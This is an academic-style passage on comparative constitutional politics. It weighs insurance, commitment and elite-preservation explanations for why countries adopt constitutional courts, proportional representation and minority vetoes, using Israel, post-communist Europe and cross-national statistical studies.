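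Countries also copy selectively. Bulgaria and South Korea both borrowed Italy's method of choosing judges, but ordinary South Koreans can take a complaint to their constitutional court, while Bulgaria's 1991 constitution allowed only designated political bodies to do so. Ginsburg attributes the Bulgarian restriction to the former communists, who were still strong enough to write a constitution quickly. Domestic politics seems to determine much of what countries take from foreign models.

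Ginsburg also allows for motives other than calculation. He attributes the openness of West Germany's court to a "strong ideological desire" for an effective system and to distrust of the ordinary judges after the war. Interests mattered too, because an accessible court suited both those who wanted social rights and those who wanted property protected.

Pasquale Pasquino is much more sceptical of insurance. In his introduction to *The Political Origins of Constitutional Courts* (2009), which he edited with Francesca Billi, he writes that Ginsburg's hypothesis is interesting but may be historically untrue in most cases, and that it generalises unduly from a French reform of 1974. Charles de Gaulle, confident of his own popularity, had created a constitutional council that only the government and a few other officials could use. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, whose party was small and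 governed in coalition, then opened it to parliamentary minorities, who began to challenge the government's laws regularly. The case fits the insurance theory almost perfectly, so generalising from it would be misleading if the case is unusual. Pasquino allows that the theory might still be useful as advice to constitution-makers. In the same volume, the Polish judge Lech Garlicki says insurance reflects only part of his country's experience, and perhaps not the most important part.

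### Israel's Basic Laws

Israel is a good case for comparing these explanations because both Ginsburg and Hirschl use it as evidence for their theories. The country was already a democracy, so its reform was not a negotiated transition, but the shift from an unchecked parliament to a powerful court was unusually sharp.

Israel's Declaration of Independence of May 1948 promised a constitution by October. The assembly elected to write it became the ordinary parliament, the Knesset, and in 1950 decided to write the constitution one chapter at a time, as a series of "Basic Laws". Sapir shows that the governing coalition largely opposed a binding constitution, while the opposition largely wanted one. David Ben-Gurion, the first prime minister, whose party expected to go on governing, led the resistance, as the insurance theory predicts for a dominant party. The Knesset did pass Basic Laws on the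 machinery of government, but every attempt at a bill of rights failed for 44 years.

In 1977 Israel's Labour movement lost power for the first time, and from then on no party could be sure of staying in office. In March 1992 the Knesset passed two Basic Laws on rights, one on the freedom to choose an occupation and the other on human dignity and liberty. The second protected property, privacy and freedom of movement, among other things, and passed by 32 votes to 21, with one abstention, in a chamber of 120. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that it stood above ordinary legislation. By 2009 the court had struck down five laws for conflicting with constitutional provisions.

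Ginsburg argues that alternation in office made politicians want protection. Hirschl replies that competition between parties cannot explain a reform whose backers came from the governing Likud, the rival Labour party and the left-wing Meretz. This reply is weaker than it looks, because two parties that take turns in government should both want a court to protect them when they lose. Two other facts are harder for Ginsburg to explain. Alternation began fifteen years before the laws passed, and the religious parties had traditionally opposed a bill of rights, even though they were small and had plenty to fear from a secular majority.

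Hirschl can explain that opposition. The Supreme Court shared the outlook of the secular, mostly European-descended elite, and religious politicians had little reason to expect its sympathy. Ginsburg himself, citing Hirschl, says that judicial review was a way to protect this elite's values as an ultra-Orthodox party grew and immigrants arrived from the former Soviet Union.

Hirschl's explanation requires that secular politicians from rival parties saw themselves as one threatened group and trusted the judges. There is good evidence for the trust, because three Supreme Court justices sat on the committee that chose judges, and by established practice nobody joined the Supreme Court without the agreement of all three. Sapir therefore finds the explanation persuasive for Israel, but doubts it as a general theory because hardly any other country gives sitting judges so much control over appointments.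 Even in Israel, politicians hostile to the court have tried since 2007 to reduce its powers in small steps and to appoint more conservative judges.

The commitment explanation requires a group whose cooperation the reformers had to win. The religious parties are the most likely candidates, and the sponsors did bargain with them, leaving out equality, freedom of expression and freedom of religion and describing Israel as a "Jewish and democratic" state. But these concessions protected the religious parties from the court, so they do not explain why anyone wanted to strengthen it. The law on human dignity also lacked an entrenchment clause, so it was a poor way to make a promise believable.

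If ideas were decisive, we should see signs that people were persuaded. Public trust in politicians had fallen very low by 1992, and there was pressure for reform. However, most of the press ignored the legislation, and fewer than half the Knesset's members turned up to vote. Ideas more obviously influenced lawyers. Aharon Barak, a justice who later headed the Supreme Court, spread the phrase "constitutional revolution" in lectures and articles after the laws passed, then wrote the doctrine into his judgments. *Judicial Constitution Making in a Divided Society* describes the revolution as driven by the court, although it rested on the Knesset's laws.

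The insurance, commitment and elite preservation explanations all assume that legislators knew what they were voting for, which is far from clear. Ginsburg writes that the two laws explicitly empowered the court to annul legislation. Yet Uriel Lynn, who chaired the committee responsible, told the Knesset, "The power has not been shifted to the judiciary." Haim Ramon, who led Labour's members at the time, later said that the legislature had not intended a revolution. Amnon Rubinstein, who proposed the law on human dignity, insists that members understood it, and cites a religious party leader who had tried to protect the law on Jewish immigration from the judges. Sapir concludes that the sponsors did not necessarily intend to deceive anyone, but made little effort to explain what might follow, and that colleagues without legal training could easily have missed the implications.

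If many of the 32 did not expect to empower the court, their hopes and fears about judges cannot explain their votes, and the motives that matter are those of a few sponsors and the judges. This weakens Hirschl's theory least, because it needs only a small number of well-placed people, and it most weakens any account that relies on a broad bargain between parties. Sapir thinks that several causes worked together and that the evidence cannot isolate one. The most defensible explanation is that alternation in power led governing parties to stop blocking a bill of rights, and elite preservation made its sponsors happy to leave it to this particular court.

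### Where the explanations part

The most revealing case would be a party that dominates the drafting, feels secure, and accepts a strong court anyway. Such a case would count against both insurance and elite preservation. It would support commitment if the party's opponents could have wrecked the settlement, and ideas or imitation if they could not. Seat counts are therefore not enough to tell the theories apart. Researchers also need to know who could call out troops or strikers, how the parties expected their support to change over the following decade, and who would choose the judges.

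| | Insurance | Commitment | Elite preservation | Ideas and imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the work | Uncertainty about who will govern | Bargaining power, especially the power to wreck the deal | Known or expected decline | Belief, or a wish for outside approval |
| Dominant party at the drafting table | Weak court, because the party expects to govern | Strong protection if opponents are dangerous, otherwise little | Strong court only if the party foresees its own decline | Little effect on the court |
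| Timing of reform | When the next election becomes hard to predict | When a group able to disrupt the settlement has to be won over | After an elite sees its support shrinking but before it loses control | When a foreign model gains prestige, or the country seeks aid or membership |
| Design of the court | Easy access for the opposition, with judges no single side controls | Whatever reassures the dangerous group, possibly a veto or second chamber instead | Judges who share the elite's values, with strong property rights | Close to a respected foreign court |
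| Fate after power shifts | Lasts while each party still expects to lose sometimes | Lasts while each side can punish a breach | Weakens once the new majority controls appointments | Lasts while the belief or the outside pressure does |

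## Do politicians who expect to lose create stronger courts? The cross-national evidence

The constitutional courts of post-communist countries differed widely in design. Ukraine's court had 19 judges and Moldova's had six. Estonian judges sat for life, while Romanian judges served six years. Ordinary people could bring cases to Hungary's court but not to Bulgaria's. If the insurance theory is right, countries where no party could count on governing should have designed stronger courts.

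Ginsburg tested this in 2002 on eighteen of these courts. He measured uncertainty by the gap in seats between the largest party or bloc and the runner-up. A party with 55 percent of the seats, facing a runner-up with 20 percent, leads by 35 points and has good reason to expect to govern. If the top two hold 30 and 28 percent, neither can be confident. He then used regression, fitting a straight line through the data, to see whether wider gaps went with smaller courts, shorter terms and more restricted access. The table converts his results into the effect of a gap 30 points wider.

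| Feature of the court | Change when the gap is 30 points wider | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | About 3 fewer | 95% |
| Length of term | About 0.9 years shorter | 75% |
| Access for citizens or ordinary courts | About 21 percentage points less likely | 70% |
| Index combining all three | About 1.9 points lower | 97% |

All four results are in the direction that insurance theory predicts and opposite to what the commitment explanation predicts. But only the results for the number of judges and the combined index meet the conventional standard of 95 percent confidence, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a pattern less than one time in twenty.

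The coefficient printed for the number of judges is -.10, which would mean that a court would have only a tenth of a judge fewer even if one party held every seat in parliament. This is almost certainly a misprint, because Ginsburg's country data give a coefficient of about -10, with the same constant and test statistic that he reports.

The sample has only eighteen countries, and leaving out any one of Russia, the Czech Republic or Moldova pushes the result for court size just below the 95 percent confidence level. Size is also a questionable sign of strength, since governments often add judges to control a court. Ginsburg had to assign a number to lifetime appointments, and he chose eleven years, the longest fixed term in the sample.

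### Measuring what drafters expected

A more basic problem with the seat gap is that Ginsburg often had to take it from the first election under the new constitution, after the drafting was over, because the previous parliament had usually belonged to a single party. A party that expected to win and then lost badly therefore looks in these data like one that was worried about losing all along. The new constitution's election rules can also affect the gap, so the bargain that created the court may also have produced part of its supposed cause.

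The measure also counts only parties, so in Russia and Belarus it leaves out the politician with the best chance of dominating the new system. Russia's gap of six points suggests great uncertainty, but President Yeltsin's side produced the 1993 constitution after he had dissolved parliament and sent tanks against it. Belarus has the smallest gap, at three points, but President Alexander Lukashenko was soon ruling it almost alone.

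Aydin-Cakir, in *Duration of the constitution-making process as an indicator of post-constitutional political uncertainty*, argues that researchers should consider everyone involved in the drafting, including the public and civil society. She proposes using the length of the process as a measure of political uncertainty, and compares Egypt's constitution of 2012 with Tunisia's of 2014. An advantage of this measure is that researchers can observe it before anyone votes. But talks can drag on for reasons other than uncertainty, such as a dispute over religion between parties that both know who will win, and they can end quickly because everyone fears a coup.

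### Two centuries of written constitutions

Ginsburg returned to the question with Mila Versteeg in *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (2014), using data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives the adoption of judicial review, but no general evidence that ideas, federalism or the international spread of norms does.

This was a much harder test than the one on eighteen courts. It used fixed effects, a method that compares each country with itself in other years, so a lasting national trait, such as a legal tradition inherited from Britain, cannot produce the result by itself. The model also allows for countries following others to which they are connected, so it tests the imitation explanation alongside the electoral one.

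The seat gap is still hard to interpret because it partly reflects whether a country is a democracy. In later research using the same measure, one-party dictatorships receive the maximum gap of 100 points. If such a state legalises opposition parties and the gap falls to 20 points, it will probably write a new constitution at around the same time, and most new constitutions since the 1980s have included judicial review. Judicial review would then be correlated with greater competition in the data, even if no party had considered that it might lose.

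Fixed effects also remove every country that never adopted judicial review, because they rely on changes within each country over time. Ginsburg and Versteeg acknowledge this. Their results are therefore better evidence about when countries adopted judicial review than about why some never did.

Their data also record only what is written in constitutions. South Korea counts as having had a constitutional court continuously since 1948, although the present court dates from 1988. The analysis excludes the United States because its constitution never mentions judicial review. Many former French colonies in Africa adopted the French constitutional council, including the rule that lets a minority of legislators refer a law to it. But many of these countries were one-party states, as Ginsburg and Versteeg point out in their later work, so there was no opposition to refer laws and the council had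 little to do.

### Courts that actually opened

Dongwook Kim and Paul Nolette tried to avoid this problem in *The Institutional Foundations of the Uneven Global Spread of Constitutional Courts* by recording the year each court began work. Their data cover 172 countries and 80 court openings between 1947 and 2019. They estimated how various conditions change the rate at which countries without a constitutional court open one.

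Countries with civil law, the code-based tradition of continental Europe, opened constitutional courts at almost six times the rate of countries with English-style common law. Countries that had become democratic within the past three years did so at about four times the usual rate. The largest effect came from the Venice Commission, a body of legal experts attached to the Council of Europe that advises governments on constitutions. In the year after it promoted a constitutional court in a country, the rate was about twenty times higher. The effect of the seat gap was in the direction insurance theory predicts, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

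Kim and Nolette count the Venice Commission as engaged when it gives an opinion on a draft law founding a court, sends a mission to the drafters or holds a seminar on constitutional courts. Less than 1 percent of their observations meet this definition. A government that asks for comments on a draft law has usually come close to deciding that it wants a court, so the Commission may have helped it establish the court, or improved the design, without having given it the motive.

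They try to rule this out with instruments. An instrument is something that affects the suspected cause but has no other connection with the result, so it works a little like a lottery that assigns the cause at random. Kim and Nolette use four:

- the share of people living in large cities
- the share who are Sunni Muslims
- the independence of courts in the Commission's leading member states, counted only for countries that belong to it
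- the distance from Washington

Their tests find no sign that countries already planning a court were the ones that attracted the Commission.

These instruments are not very convincing. City-dwellers may want a constitutional court regardless of outside advice, and a government that joins a European legal body may already intend to adopt European-style reforms. Statistical tests can detect some bad instruments, but they cannot show that urbanisation affects courts only through the involvement of Venice Commission advisers.

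The two research projects also explain different outcomes. Kim and Nolette study which countries choose a separate constitutional court, so a country that gives its ordinary supreme court sweeping power to annul laws counts as a non-adopter, even though such a court might satisfy a worried opposition. Legal tradition and foreign advice could therefore decide what kind of court a country sets up, while party competition decides how much power judges get.

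Their results on insurance are mixed. When they replaced the date a court opened with the date a constitution first provided for one, the seat gap had a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. Countries with a more dominant party were more likely to write a court into the constitution. One plausible reason is that one-party states in Africa and elsewhere copied provisions for courts they did not expect to obey.

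Kim and Nolette separated changes within countries from differences between them and found opposite patterns. A given country was more likely to open a court when the gap was narrower. They estimate that narrowing the gap by 30 points raises the odds of an opening in a given year by roughly 75 percent. But countries with wider average gaps were more likely to open a court than those with narrower ones. They regard this contradiction as a reason to doubt the insurance theory.

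The contrary result between countries seems to be weak evidence against the theory. The theory predicts that politicians want more protection when their own prospects worsen, which is a claim about change within a country. Comparisons between countries also reflect many other differences. Britain and the Nordic countries, for example, have had competitive elections for generations without setting up constitutional courts. The between-country result is also no longer significant once the model accounts for the passage of time, while the within-country result remains strong. Some of the within-country result may still come from one-party states opening up, although the model accounts for recent transitions to democracy.

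### From written powers to independent judges

Even a court that has opened may do whatever the government wants. Research on judicial independence in practice mostly relies on a scale from 0 to 1 built by the political scientists Drew Linzer and Jeffrey Staton, who combined existing measures and allowed for errors in each. Combining measures is better than trusting any one of them, but it does not remove errors they share. If experts tend to assume that courts in competitive democracies are independent, competition and independence will appear related even if they are not.

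Early tests compared countries in a single year or using averages over a decade, so they could not track political changes within a country. More recent research on democracies covers 85 countries from 1960 to 2006, with more than 2,200 yearly observations, and tries to measure both the probability of losing and the harm it would do.

Researchers estimated politicians' chance of losing with a competition index, which measures how far opposition parties control the legislature. They estimated the harm from losing with the share of a country's leaders since the Second World War who had been imprisoned, exiled or killed after leaving office. In 1970 this share was over 60 percent in Venezuela, 12.5 percent in Costa Rica and zero in India. To calculate demand for insurance, they added 1 to the share and multiplied the result by the competition score. If competition is 0.4, demand is 0.4 when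 no former leader has been punished and 0.8 when all have.

Adding 1 avoids the absurd result that demand is zero wherever past leaders have gone unpunished. But it also limits how much danger can raise the score. A country where defeat has always meant prison scores only twice as high as an equally competitive country where it never has. In 57 percent of the observations, no former leader had been punished, so measured demand is simply the competition score. The measure improves on counting competition alone, but much of its variation still comes from competition.

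Judicial independence rose with this measure of demand, and the relationship held when the analysis compared each country with itself over time and controlled for income and the age of the democracy. If there were no real relationship, a result this strong would occur less than once in a thousand times. In the instrumental-variable version, moving from a fairly low level of demand (0.37) to a fairly high one (0.57) was associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in independence, about as much as courts in several Latin American countries gained over their whole democratic history.

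Causation could run the other way, since courts that protect the opposition also make elections more competitive. The punishment of former leaders biases the results in the opposite direction. Weak courts make political trials easier, so a country with weak courts would appear to have high demand for insurance, which would hide a real insurance effect. The analysis uses the previous year's demand, but this helps only a little because courts and party systems change slowly.

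The researchers therefore looked for instruments for both parts of demand. They used the value of a country's oil production for the chance of losing, since governments with oil money can spend without raising taxes and are harder to vote out. They used the share of former leaders punished in neighbouring countries for the harm, reasoning that presidents who see this happen nearby will worry about their own fate. They multiplied the two measures, and in another version added a second instrument that used foreign aid in place of oil.

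Each of these could affect courts directly. A government funded by oil has less need to reassure taxpayers and investors that judges will protect their property. Donors often pay for judicial reform or demand it as a condition of aid. Coups or democratic reforms can also spread across a region, changing both the treatment of former leaders and the independence of judges in several countries at once.

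The standard test of whether the instruments agree gave a p-value of 0.08. A low value is a warning sign, and this one is only just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Passing the test does not prove much, because both instruments use the same figures on neighbouring countries and could be wrong in the same way. The instrumented estimates therefore add only a little to the ordinary comparison within countries.

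Davis extends the argument to autocracies by estimating each regime's yearly risk of losing power and comparing that risk with judicial independence. Regimes at higher risk tended to have more independent courts, even after allowing for economic development and the ages of the regime and the court. The risk estimate uses only facts the ruler could have observed at the time, so it comes closer to rulers' expectations than a later election result does. The comparison still cannot show whether threatened rulers chose to free the judges or had become too weak to control them.

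### Protection or weakness?

The same doubt applies to democracies. Boston, Carlson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* that independent courts can be a by-product of ineffective legislatures, even if nobody wants a strong court. When parliament cannot agree, people take their demands to judges, and parliament is also too divided to punish judges who act on them.

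Their model has three legislators and a court that favours a reform. The reform needs two votes to pass, but voting for it is a burden, and each legislator is unsure whether colleagues will support it. Suppose each member of the reforming party has a 60 percent chance of being in favour. If the party holds all three seats, a supporter has an 84 percent chance that at least one of the two colleagues will agree. If the party holds only two seats, the supporter needs the one other member to agree, and the chance falls to 60 percent. Legislators in the smaller majority are therefore more likely to leave the reform to the court.

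Boston and colleagues then examined 936 yearly observations from 44 democracies that had lasted at least five years. Courts were more independent where elections were more closely contested and where legislatures were more divided, with division measured by the chance that two randomly chosen members belong to different parties. To test the insurance theory, they used the size of the swing in party control at an election and found that it made no detectable difference.

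That last result is weak evidence because it rests on only 55 elections in 14 European countries, and Boston and colleagues do not treat it as a refutation. A large swing is also a poor measure of what politicians feared beforehand, because some landslides surprise them. The results for divided legislatures are more reliable, but they fit the insurance theory just as well, because a parliament split among many parties is both bad at passing laws and full of politicians who may soon be in opposition.

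Another difficulty is that the model explains why judges make more policy, while the data measure how independent they are. These can differ because a court can be very busy and still avoid every case that would embarrass the government.

This alternative is a more serious problem for the evidence from the 85 democracies. The competition score in that research measures how much the opposition controls the legislature, so it reflects how constrained the government is now as well as how likely it is to lose later. A constrained government would find it hard to cut a court's budget or replace its judges, whatever it expected from the next election. Judges may also become bolder on their own. The political scientist Gretchen Helmke found that judges in Argentina turned against governments that were losing power, which makes courts look more independent just when rulers have most reason to want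 insurance.

However, weak rulers do not always leave judges alone. The political scientist Maria Popova found that stronger political competition weakened courts in Russia and Ukraine. Aylin Aydın's 2013 comparison of democracies found that competition was associated with more independent courts in advanced democracies but less independent ones in developing democracies. These findings are a problem for both the insurance theory and the by-product theory outside established democracies.

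The choice of sample also limits what we can learn about negotiated transitions from the positive results. Boston and colleagues leave out the first five years of each democracy, and the research on 85 countries includes only democracies. Those choices make sense for studying how courts develop, but they leave the data weakest for the period when transitional constitutions are written. The early studies of constitutional design do cover that period, but they have weaker measures of what politicians expected.

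The best-supported finding is that when one party's dominance declines within a country, judicial review becomes more likely, and in established democracies judges then tend to become more independent. Both supporters and critics of the insurance theory have found this. The evidence that politicians strengthen courts because they fear losing is much weaker, since hardly any of these studies measure that fear separately from the politicians' weakness.

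If a government still has the majority it needs to control the courts but expects to lose that majority soon, the insurance theory predicts that it will strengthen the courts, while the by-product theory gives it no reason to. Mexico's court reform of 1994 comes close to this situation. The Institutional Revolutionary Party still held the presidency and majorities in both chambers of Congress, so weakness alone does not explain the reform. But Hirschl attributes the same reform to elite preservation, and choosing between insurance and elite preservation would require knowing what the party's leaders thought the new judges would do for them.

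## Proportional representation and minority vetoes as protection for losers

An electoral rule can protect a losing party as soon as the votes are counted, whereas a court can help only after the government has done something the party can challenge. Proportional representation narrows the range of possible results, because a party that does badly keeps more seats than it would under single-member districts and a party that does well wins fewer. A minority veto gives the losers more protection, because it lets them stop a decision themselves.

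### Votes, seats and the two-thirds line

In single-member districts, the leading party usually wins a larger share of the seats than of the votes. Under the cube rule, a rough guide for two-party contests, the ratio of the parties' seats is the cube of the ratio of their votes. If one party beats the other by 56 percent to 44, the ratio of their votes is 1.27. The cube of that is 2.06, so the winner gets about 2.06 seats for each one the loser gets, or 67 percent of the total.

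| Share of votes | Share of seats under the cube rule | Share of seats under proportional representation |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 33% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 53% | 59% | 53% |
| 56% | 67% | 56% |
| 60% | 77% | 60% |

Even if the constitution requires two thirds of parliament to approve an amendment, a party with 56 percent of the votes can rewrite it alone, including the parts that protect the opposition, if the electoral system gives that party two thirds of the seats. Under proportional representation, it would need two thirds of the votes to win that many seats. How well a supermajority rule protects losers therefore depends on the electoral system.

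Drafters who want to keep single-member districts could require more than two thirds of seats, but under the cube rule this adds little protection. A three-quarters requirement raises the share of votes needed from 56 to 59 percent, and a four-fifths requirement raises it to 61. Adopting proportional representation and keeping the two-thirds requirement raises it to 67.

Proportional representation can protect a losing party by giving it more than a third of the seats, enough to block constitutional amendments. A party with equal chances of winning 44 and 56 percent of the vote can expect half the seats on average under either proportional representation or the cube rule, so if it is risk-neutral and cares only about the number of seats, it has no reason to prefer one. But with 44 percent of the vote, it can block amendments under proportional representation, while under the cube rule it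 falls just short. In exchange, it gives up the power to amend the constitution alone when it wins 56 percent, which it would have under the cube rule.

The cube rule fails when there are more than two serious parties. If three parties have 40, 30 and 30 percent in every district, the first wins every seat. Proportional systems can also produce lopsided results. If parties need at least 5 percent of the vote to win seats, and small parties with a combined 15 percent all fall short, a party with 57 percent of the vote gets 67 percent of the seats. In Hungary in 2010, under a mixed system, a party won a two-thirds majority with about 53 percent of the party-list vote.

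The protection also depends on the size of the districts. In *Setting the Rules of the Game*, Boix (1999) compares electoral systems by their effective threshold, roughly the share of votes that gives a party an even chance of winning a seat. The threshold is 35 percent in single-member districts, about 17 percent in four-seat districts, and less than 1 percent in hundred-seat districts. Spain's constitution requires proportional representation, but many Spanish districts have only a few seats, which favours large parties.

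A minority concentrated in one region doesn't need proportional representation to win seats. If it dominates a fifth of the districts, it wins a fifth of the seats even under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most votes takes the seat. A religious minority with 20 percent of the voters in every district may win nothing under the same rule. This is part of Boix's explanation for why Canada kept plurality voting despite its large French-speaking minority, since Quebec's voters elect Quebec's members. Among smaller countries, he found that greater ethnic and religious division went with more proportional rules.

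An electoral system gives little protection if the next government can easily change it. Ireland's constitution requires proportional representation, so the governing party, Fianna Fáil, needed voters' approval to replace it with plurality voting. Voters refused in 1959 and again in 1968. *The Determinants of Electoral Reform* (Rahat and Hazan 2009) contrasts this with France and Italy, where governments needed only a parliamentary majority and repeatedly imposed new rules. But entrenchment protects whatever system is already in place. In British Columbia, 57 percent of voters supported a new electoral system, but it needed 60 percent to pass.

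### Why countries adopted proportional representation

In the last quarter of the nineteenth century, all the countries in Boix's comparison that held elections used plurality or majority rules. Belgium switched to proportional representation in 1899, and by 1919 the other small European states had followed, as had Germany and Italy. Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had not.

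In 1970 the Norwegian political scientist Stein Rokkan attributed the adoption of proportional representation to pressure from two sides. Working-class parties wanted seats in parliament, and the most threatened of the old parties wanted protection from the masses of new voters. His explanation is close to the insurance theory, but it doesn't explain why Britain's old parties, which also faced a growing labour movement, kept the existing system.

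Boix argues that established parties adopt proportional representation when they fear a new party and neither of them is clearly ahead of the other. In his example, the Socialists win half the vote, and the Liberals and Conservatives win a quarter each. Because the old parties are tied, their voters don't know which to rally behind, and the Socialists can sweep the single-member districts. If the Liberals were well ahead, Conservative voters would switch to them to keep the Socialists out, and the Liberals would not need proportional representation. Britain, where the Conservatives were the dominant party on the right, kept single-member districts.

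He tested this on 22 countries that were democracies between the world wars, then on 31 cases that included democracies restored after 1945. His measure of threat multiplies the socialist vote by the effective number of non-socialist parties, a count that gives larger parties more weight. In the interwar sample, threat and geographical size together explained 61 percent of the variation in effective thresholds. With four non-socialist parties, the model predicts a threshold of 31.5 percent if the socialists have no votes and 22 percent if they have 20 percent of the vote.

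The British Labour Party's reversal on proportional representation fits the insurance theory especially well. Until 1921 most Labour members of parliament favoured it. By 1923–24 Labour had overtaken the Liberals, and an overwhelming majority of its members opposed it.

Cusack, Iversen and Soskice (2007), in *Economic Interests and the Origins of Electoral Systems*, dispute both Boix's reasoning and his evidence. They point out that seven countries, including Germany, Italy and Norway, already had runoff elections. Right-wing voters could support their favourite party in the first round and unite behind the strongest right-wing party in the second, so the old parties did not need proportional representation to stop the Socialists.

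Boix had anticipated this objection. A runoff may keep the Socialists out, but it does so by eliminating one of the old parties. If the two are evenly matched, each has a one-in-two chance of being eliminated, and even a slightly risk-averse party would prefer proportional representation to that gamble. This is an almost pure case of the insurance argument, although the danger comes partly from an ally.

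The statistical criticism is harder to answer. The effective number of parties does not show whether one party dominates. Belgium and Australia have nearly the same score, but Belgium's Catholics won 51 percent of the vote in 1894 to the Liberals' 28, while Australia's two right-wing parties won 34 and 30 percent in 1903. Cusack and colleagues re-ran a version of Boix's model that combines threat with ethnic division and explains 33 percent of the variation across his 22 countries. Dropping three countries that lacked suitable data from before the reform raised this to 37 percent. Correcting the election dates for three others cut it to 22 percent, and the effect of threat was no longer distinguishable from chance. When they also measured dominance by the largest right-wing party's lead, the model explained only 9 percent.

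Their own explanation starts with workplaces. Where employers and unions cooperated on training, each invested in skills that would pay off only if the other side kept to the arrangement, so both wanted assurance that a change of government would not overturn the rules on training and bargaining. Proportional representation gave them parties that could defend those rules in parliament. Right-wing parties accepted it, even though it tends to produce centre-left governments and more redistribution, because they valued the cooperation more than they minded the redistribution. In the terms of the insurance theory, they were insuring the rules on training and bargaining, and accepted higher taxes as part of the premium.

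To test this, Cusack and colleagues gave 18 countries a score from 0 to 5, with one point for each of these features around 1900:

- a strong guild tradition
- widespread rural cooperatives
- well-coordinated employers
- unions organised by industry or centralised nationally
- a large export sector based on skilled work

In the 17 countries where the two theories could be compared, adding this score raised the explained variation from 7 percent to 83 percent. A country with all five features had an effective threshold about 26 points lower than a country with none.

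The result is impressive, but the score mostly separates six mainly English-speaking countries, which have none of the features, from eight countries in continental Europe or Scandinavia, which have all five. Anything else that distinguishes the two groups, such as legal tradition or the example of Britain, would also predict their electoral systems well.

Kreuzer (2010), in *Historical Knowledge and Quantitative Analysis*, challenges the historical evidence behind both theories. Cusack, Iversen and Soskice (2010) reply in *Coevolution of Capitalism and Political Representation*, rejecting eleven of his twelve corrections but conceding that they had left out party politics. They now argue that party leaders closely tied to one group, such as farmers or Catholics, could not convincingly appeal to anyone else. As contests in single-member districts became closer, these leaders risked defeat,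 and proportional representation offered "a wholly safer electoral environment". This is an insurance motive within a largely economic explanation.

Leemann and Mares (2014), in *The Adoption of Proportional Representation*, avoid the problem of comparing so few countries by studying how 284 members of the German parliament voted on a bill to introduce proportional representation. The bill passed with 55 percent in favour. Members were more likely to support it if their party had won fewer seats than its votes would justify, and if the Social Democrats were strong in their district. The proportion of skilled workers in the district, estimated from an 1895 census, made no detectable difference. Leemann and Mares also note that runoffs did not always unite the right, because some parties told their supporters to abstain or even to vote for the left.

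The result on skills does not refute the economic theory. If German employers and unions wanted to protect a national system of training, members from districts with few skilled workers could have supported it too. The result on lost seats is not clear evidence of insurance either, because a party that receives too few seats gains from proportional representation immediately, whatever it fears about the future. According to *Models of electoral system change* (2003), that motive is enough, and the rules change when a group of parties has the power to change them and each expects to win more seats. The effect of Social Democratic strength is better evidence of fear, since it appeared even after allowing for the party's lost seats and remained when Leemann and Mares left out the Social Democrats' own votes.

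All these explanations assume that parties could roughly predict how a new system would treat them. But Andrews and Jackman argued in *Strategic fools* (2005) that parties often misjudge their own prospects when they choose rules under extreme uncertainty. Poland's communists accepted majority voting for the new Senate in 1989 and won none of its 100 seats. Such mistakes make it risky to infer what politicians believed from the system they chose.

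When conditions are very uncertain, Boix expects rulers to minimise their risks and lean towards a proportional or mixed system. He also expects proportional representation to be more likely where pressure from below forced the transition to democracy, and higher thresholds to be more common where the old elite led the transition and kept substantial resources.

Uncertainty can also lead large parties away from proportional representation. Matakos and Xefteris (2015), in *Strategic electoral rule choice under uncertainty*, model parties that want office. If every party that could win has a good enough chance of winning, they all agree to adopt a more majoritarian system, because each wants to govern without a coalition partner. The larger the vote they expect for small parties, the less proportional the system they choose.

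Whether they would do so after a dictatorship depends on how bad it is to lose. Suppose two large parties are equally likely to win, and the winner governs alone under majoritarian rules but needs a coalition partner under proportional ones. Governing alone is worth 100 and governing in a coalition is worth 70. If losing is worth 0, majoritarian rules are worth 50 on average to each party and proportional rules 35. But if losing is worth −60 when the winner governs alone and −10 when the winner needs a partner, majoritarian rules are worth 20 and proportional rules 30. The two parties may therefore agree to squeeze out the small ones if they don't much fear each other, but they have reason to keep the system proportional if they fear prison or a ban.

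### Vetoes and what they cost

Proportional representation gives losers seats, but a party with 40 percent of them can still lose every vote. A minority veto lets it block some of the measures it opposes.

The simplest veto comes from a two-thirds rule, which lets any party that wins a third of the seats block a change. The drawback is deadlock, which favours whoever benefits from the existing rules. If the transition's constitution guarantees the army's budget, the army's allies need only a third of the seats to keep the guarantee, even after most voters have turned against it.

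A double majority requires a proposal to win two counts. Switzerland amends its constitution only if a majority of voters approve nationally and a majority of voters approve in most cantons. This protects small regions, but it can give a small minority a veto. Suppose a country has ten regions and five of them have 4 percent of the voters each. Slightly more than half the voters in those five regions, or about 10 percent of the national electorate, can block a change that everyone else supports.

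A group veto belongs to a named community. The 1960 constitution of Cyprus required separate majorities of the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members of parliament to pass tax laws. Turkish Cypriots had 15 of the 50 seats, so eight of them could block a tax law that the other 42 members supported. In 1961 the Turkish Cypriot members refused to extend the existing tax laws, to press for other parts of the settlement to be implemented. Two years later the Greek Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed abolishing the separate majorities and other guarantees. Fighting broke out within weeks, and the power-sharing government collapsed.

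Economists call this kind of pressure hold-up, in which someone whose consent is necessary withholds it to get a concession on something else. The Turkish Cypriots had real grievances about the settlement, but a veto gives the same leverage to a group without real grievances. Groups may also use a veto on matters that have little to do with the fears it was meant to address. In Northern Ireland, any 30 of the Assembly's 108 members could demand that a proposal win support from both unionists and nationalists. In 2015 unionists used this rule to block same-sex marriage, although a narrow majority had voted for it.

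Deadlock becomes more likely as more groups hold a veto. If three groups decide independently and each has an 80 percent chance of accepting a reform, the chance that all three accept it is about 51 percent.

Insuring a minority with a veto takes more from the government than insuring it with a court, mainly because of hold-up. Suppose a government plans ten laws, each worth 10 to it, and two of them violate the minority's rights. A court that does its job annuls those two, so the government loses 20. With a veto, the minority can block those two and also threaten to block the other eight. If it lets each of the eight pass in return for half its value, the government loses 60 in total. Unlike a court, the minority also does not have to give legal reasons for blocking a law.

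For the same reason, a veto protects losers better than a court does. They don't have to persuade a judge, and a government can't take the veto away by choosing new judges. In the earlier example, a court reduced a party's loss in opposition from 50 to 20 but made it lose 10 when it governed. Suppose a veto reduces the loss in opposition to 5 but makes the party lose 40 when it governs. At even odds, the party's average loss is 25 with no protection, 22.5 with a veto and 15 with a court. It should prefer the veto to the court only if its chance of being in opposition is above two thirds.

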